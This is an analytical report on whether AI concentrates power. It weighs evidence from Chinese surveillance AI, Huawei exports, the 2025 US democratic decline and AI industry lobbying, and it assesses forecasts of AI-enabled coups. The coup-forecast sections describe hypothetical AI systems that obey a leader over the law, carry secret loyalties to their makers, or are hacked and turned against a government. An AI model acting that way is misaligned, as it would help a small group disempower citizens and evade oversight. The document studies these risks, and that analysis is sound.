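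The reduction the study found was also roughly a quarter for a city whose security agencies had bought one standard deviation more AI. It was over half where the agencies had bought more cameras as well, but cameras alone had no such effect. These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for AI alone implies a 95% range from almost no reduction to about a half.

The researchers acknowledge that the amount of AI a city owns isn't random, even though the weather is. A city that buys facial recognition may also recruit more informers or have a more ambitious mayor. They checked several such explanations. The result barely changed when they accounted for police hiring, and neither past unrest nor local leaders' prospects of promotion made a noticeable difference to how a city responded to the weather. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect either, which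 is some evidence against the idea that AI is just a sign of competent local government. But given the margins of error, chance could explain the difference between that estimate and the one for security agencies. Overall, there is good evidence of an effect but only weak evidence for its exact size.

The study also found that a year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This fits the view in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) that state surveillance predates AI, but AI makes it much cheaper and less labour-intensive. The Chinese government would have wanted to identify protesters without AI, but it may have needed AI to identify so many of them with the officers it had.

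The regime doesn't necessarily depend on the technology. Beraja and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show AI to be the main source of China's political stability, and the Communist Party had governed for more than sixty years before the data begin. The study found a smaller response to the weather, but it didn't measure whether the regime will last longer as a result.

### Were the buyers already becoming more autocratic?

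Governments elsewhere can buy the same systems. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China's exports went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. The paper finds no such pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies or in American exports of surveillance AI.

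Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. Imports showed no sign of rising before the unrest. Mature democracies didn't respond to unrest this way, and autocracies didn't respond to it by importing more surveillance AI from the United States. So unrest probably leads some governments to buy the technology, as it did in Chinese cities.

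That finding concerns why governments buy surveillance AI, and doesn't establish whether the technology then makes them more autocratic. The quality of elections and related institutions did decline in countries that imported more of it from China during unrest. But the main comparison is between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s, so it can't show whether the decline or the purchases came first. The same governments tended to import more Chinese weapons during unrest, and institutions also seemed to decline where governments bought American surveillance AI, though that estimate was less precise. Beraja and colleagues therefore suggest that a regime's decision to tighten its control may lead to both the imports and the decline. If so, banning the exports might change little.

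They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that had imported more AI than the median during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost one time in five.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) comes closer to measuring the effect on the buyers. It examines 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, using a form of synthetic control with separate comparison groups for autocracies and democracies.

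Autocracies became more repressive online after receiving Huawei technology. Internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring increased by 20–25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests for online content by about 10% of that gap. These countries had tracked their synthetic controls until the technology arrived, so the increases don't continue an earlier divergence. The technology had no clear effect in democracies. A country's size, low income and earlier Chinese aid predicted Huawei projects, but being an autocracy did not once such factors were accounted for.

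This is better evidence than the trade study that the technology itself made a difference, although the outcomes are ratings by V-Dem's experts, who might expect Huawei to bring repression. Carter and Carter found that Chinese aid and weapons didn't lower countries' ratings, so a general suspicion of China probably doesn't explain the result, but a suspicion of Huawei in particular still could.

The larger difficulty is that most of this technology wasn't AI. Communications projects made up about 90% of the value, and much of that was ordinary network equipment. Uganda's government passed a law in 2010 allowing it to monitor private communications. In 2018, after the police had put spyware on the opposition politician Bobi Wine's phone, Huawei engineers helped them track him. The government didn't order its $126 million facial-recognition system until 2019. Autocrats could evidently use digital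 technology to strengthen their control before they had much AI. To estimate what AI adds, researchers would have to compare governments that bought facial recognition with those that bought only the networks.

Studies of language models haven't yet shown how much the models add to states' power. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had also written promotional material saying the tool's results could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. This is good evidence that people who build surveillance tools use chatbots. But a competent programmer could have fixed the same code, so the case doesn't show that ChatGPT caused more people to be watched.

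### The United States in 2025

The decline of American democracy in 2025 is a harder case, because it was very fast and happened in the country with most of the world's AI computing power. According to the V-Dem Institute, the United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in one year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues report that the part of the index measuring how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third, to its lowest level in over a century. Experts' general pessimism could hardly explain so large a fall in one year. The 24% figure may even be too low, because V-Dem rates elections only in years when a national election is held, so those scores couldn't change in 2025.

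V-Dem attributes the fall to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. But its index includes checks on the executive, so a president who escapes them lowers the score by definition. V-Dem's account therefore describes the decline more than it explains it. A fuller explanation would show how President Trump gained so much power so quickly.

The timing gives little support to AI as the cause. AI was already improving rapidly in 2023 and 2024, when V-Dem still classed the United States as a liberal democracy. The downgrade came in 2025, the year the presidency changed hands. People in Denmark, Sweden and Norway also had chatbots that year, yet those countries had the highest democracy scores in the world, and Brazil and Poland were becoming more democratic.

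These comparisons can't exclude a smaller contribution from AI, so looking at individual steps toward concentrated power also helps, as Guasti and Buštíková did for the pandemic. V-Dem describes the main steps in general terms, such as weakening checks and balances, politicising the civil service and attacking the press and universities. The table gives an example of each and adds the treatment of foreign students.

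| Step in 2025 | Earlier plan or precedent | Did it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| An order making it easier to dismiss career officials | Trump signed a similar order in October 2020 | No |
| The dismissal of about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in government | Trump removed several in 2020 | No |
| The withholding of money that Congress had approved | Trump withheld aid to Ukraine in 2019 and campaigned in 2023 on doing this more widely | No, though officials used AI to choose contracts to cancel |
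| The exclusion of the Associated Press from White House events | The White House suspended a CNN reporter's pass in 2018 | No |
| Cuts to the research grants of universities such as Columbia and Harvard | Trump threatened universities' funding during the 2024 campaign | No |
| The cancellation of foreign students' visas over political speech | Visa applicants have had to list their social media accounts since 2019 | Officials used AI, but probably didn't need it |

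Nearly all of these steps had precedents from before ChatGPT, and most required little more than Trump's signature. As in the pandemic cases, a step planned earlier can still have a newer cause. But in his first term, Trump was held back mostly by people, such as officials who refused to cooperate and members of Congress who objected. He overcame that resistance by replacing officials and gaining a more loyal party, without relying on software.

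The visa cancellations are the best candidate for an exception. In 2017 the immigration service, ICE, wanted software to judge automatically whether visitors were likely to become dangerous. It dropped the idea in 2018 after computer scientists objected that no software could do this reliably. In 2025 the State Department began using AI to search student visa holders' social media for apparent support of Hamas. The government had wanted this kind of screening before capable AI existed, and the lack of suitable technology was at least part of what had stopped it.

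Even so, AI may have had little effect on who was targeted. At a federal trial in Boston in July 2025, an ICE official testified that a team had reviewed more than 5,000 names of protesters, and that most came from Canary Mission, a website on which activists list critics of Israel. If people had already compiled the list by hand, the government could have pursued the same students without AI. To show that AI changed who was targeted, someone would have to find students whom only the software had identified. AI could also have a less direct effect, because students who believe that software scans every post may stop posting, whether or not the software works.

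Officials also used AI to cut spending. The Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led for the first months of 2025, used a language model to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. This probably made the cuts faster, and speed can give officials power when courts take months to rule. But the model didn't give anyone the authority to cancel a contract. Without it, officials could have cancelled contracts by category or at random, which would have been cruder but shifted just as much power to the president.

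AI could also have contributed earlier, by helping Trump win the 2024 election. To show this, we would need evidence that AI changed votes in the states that decided the result. Trump had already won in 2016 without generative AI, so his appeal to voters didn't depend on it.

### Political spending by AI companies and their owners

AI could also shift power in a democracy by making a few companies rich enough to influence its government. Technology companies were spending heavily on politics well before the AI boom. Google spent about $18 million on federal lobbying in 2012, or about $25 million in 2024 prices. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024 and was among the largest corporate lobbyists in the country. OpenAI spent only $1.8 million, though that was almost seven times as much as the year before. By this measure, the older platforms were still buying far more influence than the new AI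 developers, and the top spender among them spent about as much in 2024 as in 2012, after inflation.

Spending on elections has changed more. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Meta set up its own funds soon after. AI is the reason for this spending and the source of much of the money Brockman contributed. The method came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose fund Fairshake spent well over $100 million on the 2024 elections, with Andreessen Horowitz among its main donors. All these funds rely on court rulings from 2010 that removed the limits on such spending.

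None of the AI funds can explain the decline in 2025, since they were preparing for the 2026 elections and most of the steps in the table came before they existed. Musk's money is a more plausible contributor. He spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and then received an office from which to reshape the government. Most of his fortune came from the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he could have afforded the donations without his AI company, xAI, which was founded only in 2023. AI may still account for some of his fortune, because investors' hopes for self-driving cars and robots had raised Tesla's value.

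Despite its political spending, the AI industry got mixed results in 2025. Several large AI companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a measure from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. The order couldn't repeal those laws, but it gave the companies part of what Congress had refused them. If the order weakens state regulation, AI companies will have gained power partly because the presidency had become stronger, which is the reverse of AI concentrating power in the presidency.

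## Judging forecasts that AI will concentrate power

Most of the evidence so far concerns AI that made people more effective without making them unnecessary. Facial recognition helped the Chinese police identify protesters, but officers still had to arrest them. The most serious forecasts are about systems that could also do the officers' work. No country has run its police, army or civil service with AI in place of people, so past trends can't show what would happen if one did.

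A small effect now is also weak evidence about the effect later. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 soldiers to control a country. If machines replace half of them, the ruler still depends on 50,000 people who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but if machines replace all but 200, the ruler can pick 200 who won't refuse. A study of the years in which the army shrank to 50,000 might correctly find that AI had added nothing to the ruler's power. That finding wouldn't refute the forecast that AI will concentrate power, but if no present data can refute the forecast, none can support it either. The best way to judge the forecast is to break it into steps and look for evidence on each.

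### The argument in steps

80,000 Hours gives one version of the argument. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give another in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about how a small group could use AI to seize a state.

Both start from the fact that powerful people have always needed many others to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Workers can strike, resign, leak information or disobey. Stead and Hobbs point out that leaders also depend on a smaller circle. A head of state needs generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a coup, and a chief executive needs the support of a board.

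AI workers could replace these people, and a leader could then carry out a large project without persuading anyone that it was acceptable. Citizens would lose influence too, since a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and content.

The first developer to automate AI research might widen its lead over its rivals, because its AI systems could design better ones, which could then design even better ones.

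A small group could then seize power or make its existing power permanent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about military and government AI systems that obey a leader instead of the law, systems whose makers have given them secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models. 80,000 Hours adds that a group could hack an army's AI systems to disable them or turn them against the government.

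| Step | What is specific to AI | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders need many people's cooperation | Nothing | Some people already command armies, agencies or large firms |
| AI workers replace those people | One technology could replace soldiers, officials and engineers at about the same time | Someone has the authority and money to replace them |
| Automated research widens a lead | AI speeds up the making of better AI | Few developers have enough chips to take part |
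| A small group seizes or keeps power | Systems that never refuse an order, or that hide whom they serve | The group already has access to these systems, and nobody else can stop it |

Most of what is new is in the second and third rows. The other rows depend largely on power that already exists. A president who already commands the armed forces only needs them to become obedient, while a chief executive would first have to gain control of them.

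The first step is also weaker in some countries than in others. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out, whereas mature democracies almost never have coups. So AI would change more in countries where people's refusal is now a strong protection than in those where a few hundred soldiers were always enough to take power.

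### When AI works together with older advantages

Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration requires that AI enable a small group to lastingly disempower most people, but other factors can contribute. One of their examples is a government that combines AI with its existing security apparatus to repress its citizens.

It makes sense to include such cases, because citizens are no better off if the regime relies on informers as well as AI. But the forecast could then come true in a country where older advantages mattered more than AI. Estimating how much AI adds requires a second forecast of the same outcome, assuming no further progress in AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 10% chance of becoming a lasting dictatorship by 2040, and a 4% chance if AI stops improving today. This forecaster thinks further progress in AI adds six percentage points to the risk.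 Someone who says 10% and 9% is just as worried about dictatorship but thinks further progress in AI adds little to the risk. Published forecasts rarely include the second number.

### If organisations change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of that transformation. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a safe way to shorten them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed society a great deal.

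If Kapoor and colleagues are right, an army would need years to buy, test and learn to trust machines that could replace its soldiers, and courts, legislatures and voters could use those years to respond. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for one group to have sole access. And they doubt that AI is close to automating research. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers, though the team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

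80,000 Hours replies that AI may improve too fast for society to adapt, and that elections every few years could come too late to matter. Some evidence about speed now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

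Like an interrupted time series, METR's estimate overstates the acceleration if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. The index behind the estimate also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it can't settle the dispute about open-ended research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic's staff were still using AI mainly as an assistant, and Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) notes that nobody has yet found AI improving itself in a self-sustaining cycle.

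Even so, the result matters here because a developer that uses its own models faces few of the obstacles Kapoor and colleagues describe. It doesn't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust. Slow organisational change is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace soldiers and officials, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could widen a developer's lead.

Slow change could even help concentrate power if it is uneven. A ruler might order the police to adopt AI within a year, while the courts that supervise them take ten.

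Daily Maverick reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The group gives a 35–65% probability that systems able to automate virtually all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Because these forecasts have dates, we will soon be able to check them. But Kapoor and colleagues could accept that such systems exist and still expect employers to take many years to hand the work over to them, so a correct forecast about capability wouldn't establish the forecast that AI will concentrate power.

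### If institutions are already weak

Other critics think the main danger is the weakness of the institutions that should restrain powerful people. An opinion piece, Fraternité's *Le techno-utopisme de l'IA et les menaces apocalyptiques détournent l'attention des méfaits*, blames American lawmakers of the 1980s and 1990s, who taxed and supervised the young technology industry lightly and exempted online platforms from liability for what their users post. On this view, the industry's monopolies grew out of those decisions, and fear of superintelligence distracts from them. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is similarly suspicious of technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

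*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, puts more weight on the technology but also treats the outcome as a choice. It argues that power tends to gather in an engineering elite when developers aim for autonomous systems that outperform people, and that they could instead aim for systems that help people work together.

In reply to the argument about institutions, 80,000 Hours says that today's checks and balances developed in a world that runs on human labour, so even healthy ones might fail once leaders no longer need that labour. When a court orders a general to stop, for example, the order has force partly because soldiers might obey the court rather than the general.

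Past cases support the critics. Covid-19 did the most damage to democracies that were already in decline, and Huawei's technology had no clear effect on repression in democracies. But in all those cases governments still needed large numbers of people, and the forecasters expect that to change. Technology leaders may well gain from talk of superintelligence, but the forecast could still be true, so asking who benefits does not help to judge it.

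The disagreement affects which policies are needed. If weak institutions are the main problem, stronger courts and competition authorities would remove most of the danger however AI develops. If AI can undermine strong institutions, governments would also have to control who can use the most capable systems and for what purposes.

### What the survey of 272 experts measured

Expert surveys seem to offer a way around these arguments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi survey of experts, conducted between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

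| Power centralization | Result |
|---|---|
| Average chance of catastrophic harm, no new measures | 18% (95% confidence interval 12–25%) |
| Average chance of catastrophic harm, practical measures | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% |

Only weapons and cyberattacks worried more of the experts, at 26.8%.

These answers show that many specialists take the danger seriously, but they can't show how much of it comes from AI. The survey defined the risk as "AI-driven", and AI keeps advancing in both scenarios, so the drop from 18% to 11% is the experts' estimate of what the measures would achieve. Estimating AI's contribution would have required a scenario in which AI stopped advancing.

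The 18% is also ambiguous. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The risk includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power, so one expert may have been thinking of a financial loss and another of a permanent dictatorship.

The study reports other limits. Its participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. For power centralization, there are also no past cases from which to calculate a starting probability.

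The wording of a question can also change forecasts a great deal. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of AI researchers who gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047. For automating all human occupations, the survey's 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap probably reflects how people respond to the two questions.

### Observations to fix in advance

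An observation helps to decide between two accounts only if it is more likely under one than the other. To use invented figures, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is becoming a major new cause of concentrated power. They think one developer's lead has a 60% chance of widening if that is true, and a 20% chance if the prior trend is simply continuing. If the lead widens, the odds that AI is a major new cause should triple from 1:4 to 3:4, raising the probability from 20% to 43%. If the lead doesn't widen, the probability should fall to 11%. Writing these probabilities down beforehand stops both sides from claiming afterwards that they expected whatever happened.

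| Observation | If AI is a major new cause | If the prior trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to carry out a contested order | Falls quickly, and orders succeed even when many people refuse | Falls slowly, and leaders still have to replace people who refuse |
| Lead of the best AI developer | Grows by more than its extra chips and money explain | Stays at a few months and changes hands, or grows with spending |
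| Concentration across industries | Rises faster where AI replaces more labour | Rises fastest where it was already rising before AI |
| Decline of democracy | Spreads to countries with strong courts and legislatures | Stays mostly where these were already weakening |

#### Officials and soldiers

The size of an army or a civil service is a poor measure by itself. The United States had about 2.1 million people on active duty in the late 1980s and about 1.3 million in the early 2020s, mainly because the Cold War ended. It would be better to record, for one type of contested order such as the mass arrest of protesters, how many people had to take part and what happened when some refused. President Trump got past uncooperative officials by replacing them. If a future leader instead had software do their work, that would be strong evidence for the forecast.

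The count should include companies. In 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh treats this as an early warning because he expects AIs to make up 99% of the military, government and private workforce within 20 years. If a government needs fewer soldiers but can't act without a willing AI supplier, some of the soldiers' power to refuse has passed to the supplier's executives. That would concentrate power, though not necessarily in the ruler's hands.

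#### Leads between developers

The evidence so far mostly fits the prior trend. Stanford HAI found that the gap between the top models was shrinking in 2025, and that the gap between American and Chinese models had almost closed. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capability has passed from one developer to another. A related measure points slightly the other way. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this gap had widened a little since October 2025.

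Researchers should track the gap between leader and follower in both months and points, because one can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader that improves by 2 points a month, so the gap is 8 points. If AI doubles the leader's speed, and the follower's speed doubles four months later, the follower will still be four months behind, but the gap will grow to 16 points. Someone who tracked only the months would miss this change.

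Looking only at public models can also hide a developer's lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the data include models the company hasn't released. METR's assessment covers a single developer, so it can't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead or its rivals are speeding up just as much. Finding out would require similar access to several developers at once.

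A short lead over rivals would make one AI developer less likely to overpower everyone else, but it wouldn't rule out every kind of coup. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that rivals and eventually open models will catch up quickly. It argues that their catching up would make the risk worse in one respect, because a smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment.

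#### Industries where AI replaces labour

Existing studies of AI-using firms provide little evidence about this prediction. The firms that adopted AI in the 2010s hired more people as they grew, so that period can't show what happens when AI replaces workers. Firooz, Leduc and Liu forecast that market concentration will fall as AI spreads, but 80,000 Hours is mainly worried about money and influence moving from workers to owners. A test should therefore track wages as a share of each industry's income, as well as the top firms' share of sales.

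It should also rank industries by how much of their work AI could do, using job descriptions from before AI agents arrived. Ranking them by how many workers the agents later replaced could mislead, because a firm that already dominates its industry may find it easier to dismiss people. If concentration then rises fastest in the industries where AI could do the most work, and those industries had not been consolidating faster beforehand, the earlier trend would be a poor explanation for the rise.

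#### Strong and weak institutions

To compare countries, researchers could make a list, before anyone knows which will decline, of those whose courts and legislatures were strong and stable in 2022. The critics who blame weak institutions would expect most of these countries to remain democratic even if they use a lot of AI.

The decline of one strong democracy wouldn't be enough to prove the critics wrong. American democracy declined very quickly in 2025, and almost none of the main steps needed AI. Such a decline should count as evidence for the forecast only if the country's leaders used AI to do something that officials, judges or soldiers would otherwise have prevented.
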